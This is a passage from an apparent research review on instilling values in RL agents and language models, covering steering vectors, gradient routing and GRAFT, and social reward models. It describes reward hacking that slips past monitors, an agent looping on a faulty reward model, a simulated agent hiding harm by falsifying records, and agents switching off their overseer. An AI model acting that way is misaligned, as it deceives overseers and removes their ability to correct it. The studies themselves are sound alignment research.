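Adding this vector at the fork makes the activations somewhat more like those in the top row. But an agent in the top row moves right and then down to the goal, so there is no reason for this change to make the agent go up at the fork, and it may even make the agent go down. The CAA results are consistent with this, since the wanted route became slightly less common in both directions, but the drops are within the variation between repeated fits.

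The cheese vector avoided the problem because it came from two different pictures, so the activations differed before the mouse moved. The two-route gridworld has nothing like the cheese that a researcher could remove, and the examples differ only in what the agent does.

Contrasts between episodes can work in other settings. In simulated kitchen tasks, Miao and colleagues raised a robot policy's average success rate from 0.43 to 0.80 with COAST, while CAA raised it by only 0.04. They compared successful attempts with failed ones, and a robot arm that is about to fail may already be in a slightly different position from one about to succeed. The robot policies also generate each action in several internal steps, either by refining random noise or by producing the action piece by piece, so their activations can differ between two attempts that start from the same observation. The gridworld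 result therefore applies most directly to policies that choose between actions from identical activations.

### Building the vector from the chosen actions

Policy Gradient Steering starts from the actions. The researchers score each episode, giving +1 for the wanted route and −1 for the other. For every action in the batch, they calculate which small change to the activations would have made that action more probable. They then average these changes, weighting each by how well the episode turned out:

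$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[(G_t - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t|o_t)\right]$$

Here G_t is the total score from step t onwards, b is the average score, and o_t is the observation at step t. The full formula has another factor for episodes that a different policy produced. This is the usual policy-gradient estimate, but with the gradient taken with respect to the activations h instead of the weights. The researchers add the vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations and can remove it at any time.

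An example with invented numbers shows why the vector is not zero at the fork. Suppose the policy can only go up or down, and that h consists of two activations, h₁ and h₂. The probability of going up depends on h₁ − h₂ through the usual S-shaped curve and is currently 0.43. The gradient for "up" is then (0.57, −0.57), and the gradient for "down" is (−0.43, 0.43). With one example of each route, scored +1 and −1, the average is

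$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.57, -0.57) - (-0.43, 0.43)\right] = (0.5, -0.5)$$

Adding v once raises the probability of the "up" action from 43% to 67%, and adding it twice raises it to 85%. The two examples have identical activations, but their gradients differ because their actions differ.

A vector that is too strong would disrupt everything else the policy does. Poupart and colleagues can set the strength by choosing a budget ε for how much the policy's action probabilities may change on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A local approximation then gives

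$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^{T}Fv}}$$

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to changes in the activations. In the invented example, vᵀFv is about 0.245, so a budget of 0.1 gives a strength of about 0.90 and raises the probability of going up to 65%. The actual divergence is then almost exactly 0.1, so the approximation works well here.

In the real gridworld, one example of each route was enough for Policy Gradient Steering to reach a 0.82 probability of taking the top route. With a shared budget of 0.1, steering reached 0.80 and fine-tuning reached 0.83, but the steering vector has 32 numbers, while fine-tuning changed 484. Building the vector from more episodes did not reliably help. Between 4 and 64 episodes, the probability ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 with no clear trend.

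The vector's effect looks much more like a general push upwards than a preference for the top route. The method adds the same vector on every square. On the starting square, the average probability of moving up rose from 0.42 to 0.73. In the top right corner, where the agent has to move down to reach the goal, the probability of moving down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the probability of moving up, into the edge of the grid, rose from 0.05 to 0.19. A push upwards and a preference for the top route produce nearly the same behaviour in this gridworld, because the fork is the main place where moving up makes a difference. In a maze where the preferred route sometimes led down, a push upwards would be a poor proxy for that preference, like the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right.

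### Chess and football

Poupart and colleagues also tested the method on more complicated policies, including Maia-1500, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a particular level. For each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), they built a vector from 40 puzzles. Each vector alone multiplied the probability of the correct move in new puzzles by about 1.5 on average, slightly more than fine-tuning did. With all three active, the factor was about 2.2, almost the same as for fine-tuning, although the vectors used 1,152 numbers and fine-tuning used 663,552. On versions of Maia trained on weaker and stronger players, other methods sometimes did slightly better.

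With all three vectors active, each tactic improved at least about 1.5 times as much as with its own vector alone. The researchers take this to show that the objectives are compatible. It may also mean that the vectors are less specific than their names suggest. If the pin and skewer vectors help with forks, all three may partly encode something like "play the sharp move that solves the puzzle". The combined vectors also changed the policy about seven times as much as the budget for each one allowed, so some of the extra gain may come from the size of that change.

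In football, the method had its clearest success with a team policy that rarely passes. The vector raised its completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, while fine-tuning with the same budget made no real difference. The vector also worked against opponents not used to build it. But vectors for winning back possession barely changed how often teams did so, and a vector meant to increase shots reduced the most attacking team's average from about 24 to 15. Each figure comes from only five matches, and the results varied widely among them.

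### Representing a concept and changing a choice

The gridworld is a clear case in which a vector could reliably show whether a concept is present in the network's activations, yet hardly change the agent's choices when added to them. The CAA vector presumably shows the concept's presence quite well, since it comes from the difference between squares in the top row and squares in the bottom row.

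In the Heist study, the researcher trained linear probes, which predict something from a weighted sum of activations, to identify the agent's current target. The probes in the third layer were right 99.3% of the time. But steering vectors for particular objects redirected the agent far less effectively than adding the same number everywhere.

The difference also appears in language models, where contrastive methods often do work. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared vectors for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in three models. The vectors ranged from the plain difference between average activations, which is the CAA vector, to a version adjusted to be a better detector. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the vectors that steered best lay closer to the plain difference than the ones that detected best did.

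The formula for the ideal detector suggests why. If Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ describes how much the activations vary for other reasons, the best detector under standard assumptions is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concept raises two activations by 1 each, and that their variances are otherwise 0.1 and 10. The detector gives them weights of 10 and 0.1, so the second, noisier activation has little effect on its output. But that activation may matter just as much to what the model does next, and a vector that leaves it out makes only half of the change that normally occurs when the concept is present.

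A detector can also rely on activations that have little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions where changes strongly affect later layers. The restriction lowered median detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4% but substantially improved steering. For this reason, *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading a variable and steering with it together as a stronger test than either alone.

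The distinction matters for a concept such as human control. Suppose developers build a vector by comparing episodes in which people kept control of a system with episodes in which they lost it. Much of the difference would come from after the decisive action, such as whether people still give instructions and whether the off switch still works. The vector might detect human control accurately without making the system more likely, when added, to choose the action that preserves it. Policy Gradient Steering would act on the choice itself, but its vector might capture only the actions that happened to score well in those episodes.

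*Searching for Goals*, a study of a larger agent, suggests that changing the weights may work better than changing the activations. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a survival game in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes on its activations accurately predicted its likely goals, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, so the results gave no evidence that the network represented a goal beyond what was obvious from the situation. Steering with the activation probes' vectors did not redirect the agent.

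The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward for killing cows, and transplanted only the weights that had changed most back into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy on the new reward. The researchers suspect that this strengthened immediate habits the agent already had, such as approaching a nearby cow, and doubt that it redirected long-term planning. The transplanted weights also differed from goal to goal, so there was no single setting that could be adjusted to give the agent an arbitrary new goal.

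## Diamond and ghost: training a goal into a chosen part of the network

The researchers who studied the cheese-maze mouse and the Heist agent had to search a trained network for whatever represented its goal. Designers could skip that search if they chose, before training, where in the network a goal would form. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this and tried it on a small agent that could pursue either a diamond or a ghost. Turner, who supervised the mouse work, also worked on this paper.

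### Choosing which weights an experience can change

In ordinary training, any experience can change any weight in the network. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by a mask before applying them. In the simplest case, experience i changes the weights θ_k in part k of the network by

$$\Delta\theta_k = \eta\; m_{i,k}\; g_{i,k}$$

where g is the usual gradient, η is the step size, and m is a number that the designers choose for that kind of experience and that part of the network. A mask of 1 leaves the change alone and a mask of 0 blocks it. If every mask is 1, this is ordinary training.

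The mask affects only learning. The whole network still helps to choose every action, including the parts that cannot learn from the result.

### A grid with labels on only some squares

The agent moves around a 5×5 grid with a diamond on one random square and a ghost on another. An episode ends when the agent reaches either of them or after 32 steps. The designers want it to go to the diamond and not the ghost, but each of the two squares has a label with probability p. If the agent finishes on a labelled square, the training program learns which object was there. If the square has no label, the program learns only that the agent reached one of the two objects. The agent always sees both objects and which squares have labels. Cloud and colleagues let it see the labels to represent a system that can tell when its supervisors are able to check its work.

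No reward function can specify the wanted behaviour here. For any unlabelled grid, there is another that differs only in that the diamond and the ghost have swapped places. An episode that ends on the left-hand object gives the reward function the same input in both grids, so it must receive the same reward. Any reward that makes the diamond strictly the better choice in one grid therefore makes the ghost strictly the better choice in the other, although the agent should choose the diamond in both.

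Almost every grid here separates the diamond from the ghost, whereas CoinRun's training levels did not separate the coin from the wall. But the reward function, which was correct in CoinRun, usually does not detect whether the agent chose the diamond or the ghost. The agent may still apply what it learned in labelled grids to unlabelled ones, but it has no incentive to do so, because it can see when the labels are missing.

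### Two experts and a gate

The policy contains two small networks, a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and a third network called the gate. In situation s, the gate outputs a number Γ(s) between 0 and 1 that determines how much each expert contributes:

$$\text{output}(s) = \Gamma(s)\,E_{\text{diamond}}(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_{\text{ghost}}(s)$$

A final layer turns this output into probabilities for the four moves. The experts start out with nothing but their names to distinguish them, and training makes them different:

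1. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching either object, so it learns to go to both.
2. If it finishes on a labelled diamond, the update changes the diamond expert but not the ghost expert, and a separate training signal moves the gate towards the diamond expert.
3. If it finishes on a labelled ghost, the same happens with the experts reversed.
4. If it finishes on an unlabelled square, an ordinary update changes both experts and the gate.
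5. After training, the designers fix the gate at 1, which removes the ghost expert's influence entirely.

A few labels could also affect the unlabelled episodes, because under this formula the gradient that reaches each expert is multiplied by that expert's share of the output. Suppose the gate has learned from labelled episodes to output 0.1 when the agent is heading for a ghost. In an unlabelled episode where the agent does the same, the ghost expert's output then receives nine times as much of the gradient as the diamond expert's.

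A blog post also called *Gradient Routing* describes the approach as letting the agent learn to seek ghosts and then removing that tendency. Training never discourages the agent from going to a ghost, so the agent has no reason to behave differently when a label is present.

### Five per cent of the labels

Cloud and colleagues compared this agent with two others. Their "naive" agent trained on every episode, with a penalty of 1 for reaching a labelled ghost and a reward of 1 for reaching anything else. For the "data filtering" agent, they discarded every episode that ended on an unlabelled square. All the agents trained for 328 million steps. The researchers then scored them on 512 new grids, giving 1 for a diamond and −1 for a ghost, with a discount of 0.97 per step.

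The naive agent learned to avoid labelled ghosts, but it went to an unlabelled ghost every time the ghost was closer than the diamond. This is the best policy for the reward it received. The agent trained with data filtering did not learn the direct route to the diamond when labelling was below 40%, however long it trained. Filtering discards episodes based on how they end, which depends on where the agent chose to go, so the remaining episodes are a biased sample.

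The routed agent did better than both at low levels of labelling. It achieved a useful score with p at 1%. At 5%, when about 90% of grids have no labels, it matched what the other methods achieved with six times as much labelling. Even this comparison favours the other methods, because their scores improve with labelling largely as a result of more test grids having labels, not because they behave well without them.

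The researchers also trained an agent that could see how every episode ended but learned from only a random share p of them. This breaks the rules of the problem, so the agent serves only as a reference point. At 10% labelling, it needed three to four times as many training steps to catch up with the routed agent, but it finished about 0.2 higher.

The routed agent fell short because it walks into a ghost when one lies on the shortest path to the diamond. Stepping on a ghost earned a reward in training, so training did little to teach the diamond expert to go around one. The designers wanted an agent that reaches the diamond and avoids the ghost, but this one pursues diamonds and is indifferent to ghosts. It is still a large improvement on the naive agent, but it only partly answers whether they installed the concept they intended.

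### Absorption

The small number of labels needed is surprising, because every unlabelled episode could have taught both experts to seek both objects. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Routing a few labelled examples to one part of the network creates useful features there. Those features also contribute to the network's output on similar unlabelled examples, which reduces the error on them, so training is less likely to create the same features in the rest of the network.

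The explanation resembles blocking, the effect that made Brown and Young's agents value crosses only a little when they already valued red. Here the designers use the effect deliberately.

Some of the evidence comes from language models. In one, the word "California" could change the middle layers during training only through a single activation. After training, the words most closely associated with that activation included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which the researchers had not routed. In another model, they routed some of the children's stories about trees and forests to extra neurons, then deleted the neurons. When only some of these stories had labels, deleting the neurons reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. An older method that activates only one module for each kind of text did not have this effect. This fits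 the hypothesis, since a module that is switched off cannot reduce the error.

In the gridworld, routing alone did not produce absorption. When the researchers fixed the gate at 0.5 throughout training, the experts began to specialise but, on average, later lost their specialisation. A gate without routing did not reliably produce specialisation either. The result therefore depends on the designers building a structure that can send unlabelled experience to the right expert.

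### From a gridworld to language models

Language models can develop a habit similar to the naive agent's choice of unlabelled ghosts. Developers often reward a model for passing an automatic check, and the model may learn to pass it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A monitor, a program meant to detect reward hacking, catches only some cases. If developers penalise those cases, the model may learn to reward hack in ways the monitor misses.

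Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted routing to this problem in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), freezes an existing model and adds two small groups of new neurons, called adapters, to every layer. When the monitor flags an attempt, the update changes only the "forget" adapter; otherwise, it changes both that adapter and the "retain" adapter. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

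The monitor must not influence the reward, even indirectly. Blocking half of the update on flagged attempts would make the model learn flagged behaviour more slowly than unflagged behaviour, which would again favour behaviour the monitor misses. The researchers therefore double the update to the forget adapter on those attempts.

Deleting an adapter could also leave the model unable to function, because the retain adapter has never worked alone on the main task. To prevent this, the researchers at the same time train the retain adapter alone on additional examples from an anchor environment. This environment is similar in form to the main task but gives the model no way to earn reward without doing the work.

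### An arithmetic puzzle with an imperfect check

The largest reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The model had to combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it could pass the check in several ways without solving the puzzle. The anchor environment was ordinary programming problems. The monitor caught every case of one kind of unintended behaviour and no cases of the other kinds.

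| Model | Share of attempts with unintended behaviour |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Ordinary training | more than half |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26%, of a kind the monitor misses |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT before deletion | up to 38% |
| GRAFT after deletion | 1.6% |

A developer relying on the monitor would have been badly misled about the penalised model, because the monitor no longer flagged anything. Changing the size of the penalty made no real difference.

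The researchers measured skill on a version of the puzzle that the model could pass only by solving it. The GRAFT model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's, similar to the best of the other methods. The two adapters without routing gave the same gain, so routing removed the unintended behaviour but did not cause the improvement in skill. Training on the programming problems alone improved the solve rate only slightly.

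Two of the other methods also encourage the unwanted behaviour, but only during training. Inoculation prompting does this by requesting the behaviour in the training instructions, and preventative steering does it by adding a steering vector for the behaviour. Both led to less of the behaviour than ordinary training did, but more than GRAFT did, and their solve rates were lower than GRAFT's. But when only half of the puzzles had an exploitable check, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures.

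### Smaller models and a larger one

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million weights in six simple text environments, such as sorting numbers or answering questions about cities. Penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the behaviour the monitor could detect but left high rates of the behaviour it could not. GRAFT reduced both kinds of behaviour more than any other method they tested. GRAFT often still had a substantial effect when the monitor caught only 10% of the cases it could detect.

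In these environments, the model trained with GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than one trained with penalties. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model attempted the unintended behaviour on every prompt, so it never produced correct answers that training could have reinforced. GRAFT could not break this pattern because it does not change the reward, but penalties helped slightly. In an addition task, when the researchers swapped the cases that the monitor could detect with those it could not, the GRAFT model showed unintended behaviour about 60% of the time. They had originally chosen the detectable cases without reference to GRAFT's performance, but the result shows how much can depend on that choice.

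Anchoring also mattered more here than in the arithmetic puzzle, where leaving it out made no significant difference. Without it, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six environments and below the starting model's level in another.

The researchers tested a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. It learned by imitating records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained unintended behaviour, and only a fifth of those were labelled. The researchers then gave the model 99 new tasks and told it to find ways around the intended solution. The GRAFT model did so in none of them, while a model trained on perfectly filtered records did so in about 30% and one trained with two adapters but no routing did so in about 80%.

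The result shows how strongly routing suppressed the tendency, although the researchers point out that ignoring an instruction is not always desirable. Under normal instructions, routing's advantage was unclear. Most methods produced the behaviour in fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model without routing solved more tasks correctly. Each method had only one training run.

### Is absorption responsible?

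Ward and colleagues describe three mechanisms that could explain why GRAFT also removes behaviour the monitor never flags:

- Once the model has learned a detectable way to get the reward, it gains little by exploring others. This seems to have happened in the arithmetic puzzle, where undetectable kinds did not emerge during training.
- The forget adapter may already make undetected cases likely, so they cause only small updates. Inoculation prompting relies on the same effect.
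- The forget adapter may absorb most of each update because it already contains relevant features.

A lack of exploration cannot explain the supervised result, because the training records were fixed in advance. It also cannot explain the results in the small environments where the model kept producing undetectable cases throughout training. But the researchers call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory tests, the two adapters' updates did not differ much in size, although absorption predicts that they should.

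*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (2026) describes a small independent test of whether absorption can work without labels from the training attempts. The experimenter used invented pairs of honest and dishonest solutions to set the starting weights of two adapters in a 4-billion-weight model, so that one adapter was already biased towards dishonest solutions. Deleting that adapter after training reduced unintended behaviour from 53% to 20% on only 32 prompts. An adapter's starting weights alone can apparently lead it to absorb some of the relevant learning, but the effect was much weaker than in the experiments with labels.

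An earlier test in the same project had seemed more successful until the experimenter tried a steering vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves, which worked just as well. The unwanted examples came from a different source than the rest, so almost any meaningful vector could separate them. The two kinds of square in a gridworld are even easier to separate, so success there is limited evidence that routing will find the right boundary in a harder case.

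### Keeping a goal and removing a behaviour

The diamond agent and the GRAFT models provide different kinds of evidence about installing a value, because the gridworld designers chose a goal and kept the part of the network that pursued it, while developers using GRAFT identify a behaviour they do not want and keep everything else. Later work has mostly taken the second approach. For example, Anthropic's Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (2026) use routing in a single training run to approximate several models trained on differently filtered data.

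Isolating the diamond and removing the ghost are equivalent only because the grid contains nothing else. If it also had a star, and the labels identified only ghosts, removing the ghost expert would leave an agent that goes to diamonds and stars, and nothing in the method would make it prefer diamonds. The GRAFT results likewise show that a model has stopped doing something, but not what it values instead.

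Mistaken labels would also do more harm when the aim is to keep a goal. If a monitor wrongly flags an honest solution, GRAFT wastes a good example by sending what the model learned from it to the adapter that the developers will delete. If a ghost is mislabeled as a diamond, the gridworld method trains ghost-seeking into the expert that the designers will keep. The experiments varied the number of missing labels but not the number of false ones.

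### What remains has to work alone

Deleting part of a network is useful only if the rest still behaves coherently. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the shortest path to a ghost, from a disposition, which determines whether the agent takes that path. Capabilities are hard to separate because different goals share them, as when the skill of finding a path to a ghost also helps in finding a path to a diamond. Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions to be easier to separate. But after one is removed, the remaining part of the network has to control the agent in situations the deleted part used to handle, and training may not have prepared it to act well there. The diamond expert coped with this in a small, symmetrical grid, but there is no general reason to expect the same elsewhere.

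Training the network further after the deletion could repair such damage, but it could also change the disposition the designers wanted to keep. If the diamond agent kept learning from its original reward, it would again earn 1 for every ghost, so the method offers no protection against further learning. GRAFT's anchor environment avoids part of the problem by preparing the retain adapter before the deletion, but it needs a task in which the unwanted behaviour earns nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that such a task may be hard to find.

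The results are also sensitive to which data the designers route, which part of the network they choose and how strong they make the masks. Cloud and colleagues found it hard to balance removal against general performance, and they thought lost performance would be the most likely reason if the approach failed. A reader commenting on *Gradient Routing* similarly said that modular training had never caught on because networks do better when all their parts can share what they learn.

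Elsewhere in the comments, one of the researchers wrote that the team had failed to use routing to remove knowledge from an already trained model. Ward and colleagues did start from trained models, but they mostly removed behaviour that the new training would otherwise have produced. A developer who wants to route a value would probably have to start before the model acquires a competing one.

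## Social reward: agents that keep a value after the reward stops

The diamond agent kept its goal only because its designers stopped training it. An agent that keeps learning still needs reward, but the people who used to supply it may have left. Children face a similar problem when they grow up, and many still follow what their parents taught them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models this with a small agent that learns to predict its caregiver's rewards and later rewards itself using those predictions.

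### When the caregiver leaves

The agent moves around a 5×5 grid with three obstacles and a green square. It can turn on the spot or step forward, and each forward step carries a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver, which is part of the program, gives a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reaches the green square. The program then draws a new grid, so the agent can collect more than one reward in a 20-step episode.

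The caregiver is present for the first 6,000 episodes, which the researchers call the socialization phase. It is absent for the next 6,000, but the agent keeps learning.

An ordinary PPO agent learns to reach the square in the first phase and quickly stops doing so in the second. If the square is four steps away, walking to it earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 with the caregiver present and −0.18 without. Turning on the spot carries no penalty, so further training teaches the agent to stay where it is.

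Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy is an internal social reward model, a second network with the same architecture as the policy. During socialization, it learns to predict the caregiver's reward for a single action in a given situation. The agent's total reward at each step is then

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where R_e is the cost of moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the internal model's prediction. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when it is absent.

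The agent with the internal model reached the square as often after the caregiver left as an agent whose caregiver stayed, on average over ten runs.

### Learning in new mazes without the caregiver

To test whether the value carried over to new tasks, the researchers socialized agents in grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. The agents trained there for another 6,000 episodes with only the internal reward. Their score was the reward the caregiver would have given them over 100 new episodes.

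These agents scored significantly higher than a "frozen" agent, which went straight from one obstacle to five with no further training. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of an "oracle" agent that kept receiving the caregiver's real rewards in the new grids (p = 0.32), although ten runs could be too few to detect a modest difference. The internal model also helped in all but one of a few hand-designed grids, and in that one every agent was already doing about as well as possible.

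This comparison shows that the reward model generalised well enough to train a better policy than the frozen agent's. It does not show that the original policy generalised, because the frozen agent had no chance to practise with five obstacles. It makes sense that the reward model generalised, since it only has to recognise arrival at the green square, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right. An agent that keeps its reward model can use it to relearn how to reach the goal.

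But the goal looked the same in every grid, so these tests don't show whether the internal model rewards "the green square" or "anything green".

### Clearing the way for another player

In a second set of mazes, the caregiver rewards the agent when another player, colored green, reaches a green square. A boulder blocks the only route to the square, but the agent can pick it up and put it down elsewhere. The green player walks to the square as soon as a path exists and otherwise stays put.

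The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. The ordinary agent soon stopped helping, while the agent with the internal model kept clearing the way in new mazes.

What the caregiver rewards affects what the agent learns to value. Rewarding the agent for moving the boulder would teach it that moving boulders is the goal, though Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that this might be the more natural choice, since moving the boulder completes the agent's part of the job. Rewarding the final outcome avoids this mistake. But because the green player always heads for the green square, the agent may have learned to get the player to that square rather than to help it reach its destination, wherever that is. Giving the green player a different destination would test which of these the agent learned.

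*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes another way to give an agent a stake in what happens to others. The agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to another agent's moves to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. Nobody has to reward it for helping. The estimate matches the other agent's reward only if both have the same reward function; otherwise, the agent judges the other's situation by its own goals.

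### Going round in circles

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained an internal model on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward went up while the number of goals it reached went down. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty model rewarded, without ever reaching the green square. The researchers call this reward hacking.

Small errors can cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.05 for turning in one corner. Twenty turns there earn 1.0, while two trips to the square earn at most 0.8. The model's average error over the caregiver's records might still be tiny, because the agent seldom turned in that corner during socialization. It goes there later because the model overestimates the reward.

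Each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the model's squared prediction error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more social reward is smaller than the burden on the caregiver of giving it. The loops are a reason to delay independence, because average prediction error understates the damage that a few overestimates can do once the agent learns from them.

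### Watering the cacti

A reward model can also be accurate everywhere the caregiver watched and wrong elsewhere. The clearest later evidence is in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025), which studies an agent that waters plants in a 10×10 room. The agent gets +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but it sees these rewards only in the left half of the room. The researchers trained a reward model in that half and used its predictions as the reward throughout the room.

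The agent watered plants almost equally well in both halves. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one carried a penalty of 1 that the agent never observed. The agent watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though its input encoded them differently.

In a further experiment, the left half contained both plants and cacti, so the model could learn the difference. The right half also contained unfamiliar plants. The agent watered one unfamiliar kind an average of about 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for ordinary plants in the left half, though the first figure is very uncertain. The researchers suggest that this was because the code for that plant was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. If so, the model had partly learned to reward being unlike a cactus.

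To make the agent more cautious, they trained 500 reward models from different starting weights. They repeatedly drew ten of these models and trained the policy on the one that gave it the lowest reward. This cut the watering of that unfamiliar plant by about four fifths, while the agent watered ordinary plants slightly more often. The agent loses little by being cautious in this room because leaving a plant dry carries no penalty. Caution would be harder to apply where failing to act also does harm.

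### Does the agent value the square or the signal?

The agent still maximises a reward signal, which it now generates itself, but this alone doesn't rule out that it values something beyond the signal. Human brains have internal reward signals too, and few people conclude that a parent values only the signal and not the child. A better test is what an agent does when the signal no longer matches the thing it is supposed to value. In that situation, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent, with its undertrained model, followed the signal.

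The agent may not have been aiming at the signal all along. Its policy picks actions without using the reward model, and a well-trained policy may simply head for green squares. But further training reinforces any behavior the reward model scores too highly, so the policy keeps that goal only while the model's predictions support it.

The persistence is also partly built in. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent sees no more rewards, but the task is the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. The variable P applies this idea by making the program treat the caregiver's absence as missing information, not as a reward of zero. The internal model learns only from the caregiver's rewards, so it stays fixed once they stop. If it had kept training on zeros,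 the agent would presumably have given up on the square, like the ordinary agent. Byrnes's plan needs a similar protection against updating, but such protection also preserves mistakes in the model.

Another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments gives some evidence that an agent can stop depending on rewards it sees. The agent could give up 0.2 reward on any step to see its reward. An agent trained to count unseen rewards as zero learned to do this all the time. The agent with a reward model soon stopped doing it and still watered the plants, relying on the model to predict the rewards it no longer saw.

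Stronger evidence would require an opportunity to tamper. Suppose Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid contained a button that made the internal model predict 0.4 wherever the agent stood. An agent that valued reaching green squares, and understood the button, would not press it, because pressing it does not bring the agent to any green squares. An agent that learns by trial and error would probably press the button by accident, receive the reward and then press it more often. To pass this test, an agent would have to judge the plan of pressing the button by its current values, as Byrnes expects his planning agent to do.

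An agent that values the concept should also treat its reward model as fallible. If the caregiver came back and corrected an error, the agent should accept the correction even if that reduced its internal reward. An agent that valued only the signal would have no reason to accept the correction.

### A child that can hide the evidence

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, ran something close to a tampering test. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that AI systems should relate to people as a mother does to her child. Balogh reverses the roles, so that a "mother" network raises a "child" network to look after other people and then leaves.

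In this small simulated world, people ask for water and the child has two steps to serve them. If the water is poisoned, the child has to replace it first. The child also earns reward from a task of its own. A separate part of the child, the care measure, rates each action from 0 to 1 by how it affects the person. The child may choose only actions rated at least 0.5, or the highest-rated ones if none reaches that level.

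In one set of trials, Balogh added an action called "hide", which earns a high reward and leaves the person without water, but falsifies the record of what happened. One child's care measure was learned from the reported outcomes. It rated hiding at 1.00, and the child hid on almost every step. The child caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, while the reported rate was zero. Balogh computed the other child's measure from the person's actual state. That measure rated hiding at 0.20 when it would leave a request unserved, and the child's rate of harm was only 0.012, which was unavoidable in this world.

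This clearly illustrates the difference between tracking a concept and tracking reports about it, but Balogh created that difference by choosing what the measure was about. The second child started with a correct definition of harm and a correct model of its ordinary actions, so the trial does not show how an agent could acquire the concept from a caregiver's feedback. Balogh also notes that the measure would fail if the child could fake the person's relief itself.

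The second child's good conduct also depends on the rule that blocks low-rated actions. In an earlier test without the rule, three of five children gave people poisoned water even though their care measures were correct. The rule uses the measure to exclude unacceptable actions, and the policy then chooses among the rest according to its own reward. A child that cared about people in the everyday sense would not need a rule to keep its other interests in check.

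The child's concern for the people being served also did not extend to the mother. Balogh calculated that if the child could switch her off to stop her from interrupting its rewards, doing so was the better choice when the reward for helping was less than about 0.82 times the reward for the child's own task. In simulations with a ratio of 0.5, children whose harmful proposals ended their own run of rewards frequently switched the mother off.

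### New lessons after the caregiver has gone

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's internal model stays fixed after socialization, so their experiment cannot show whether further learning would change it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that keeps revising its values. The agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, based on how often each has earned a reward. The researchers ask what happens if the agent learns from people and then trains in an environment that rewards only the task.

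In an invented example, an agent has had 100 experiences in which following the rule earned the reward. It takes 100 task-only experiences before the agent is as likely to break the rule as to follow it. With 1,000 rewarded experiences, it takes 1,000, so deeper socialization is harder to reverse. But the agent with 100 rewarded experiences breaks the rule about 9% of the time (10 out of 110) after only 10 task-only ones. An agent that remembers only its last 100 experiences becomes as likely to break the rule as to follow it after 50 task-only ones, however long its socialization lasted.

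Balogh studied bad lessons mixed in with good ones. In the simulated world, leaving a request unserved has a correct rating of 0.2. If a fraction f of the later teaching comes from a source that rates everything at 1, the learned rating settles at

$$0.2(1-f) + f$$

This reaches the permitted level of 0.5 when f is 0.375. At f = 0.25, the ratings changed considerably but the child's decisions did not. At f = 0.40, the care measure began to permit harmful actions after 27 updates.

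The child's behaviour changed more slowly. At the four levels of bad teaching that broke the protection, the child took another 129 to 535 updates to start choosing wrongly more than once in a thousand decisions, because the policy first had to learn what the measure now allowed. During that time, a tester who watched only the child's actions would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The concept itself can also shift as the network learns. To test this, Balogh trained networks on a new task designed to make the internal representations of a harmless and a harmful word more alike. The program accepted a change only if the network still got every required judgement right by a fixed margin. Otherwise, it tried a smaller change or rejected the change. All three networks kept every judgement and still improved at the new task, although the program rejected 72 of 120 proposed changes to one of them.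 Without this check, the networks made up to 18 wrong judgements.

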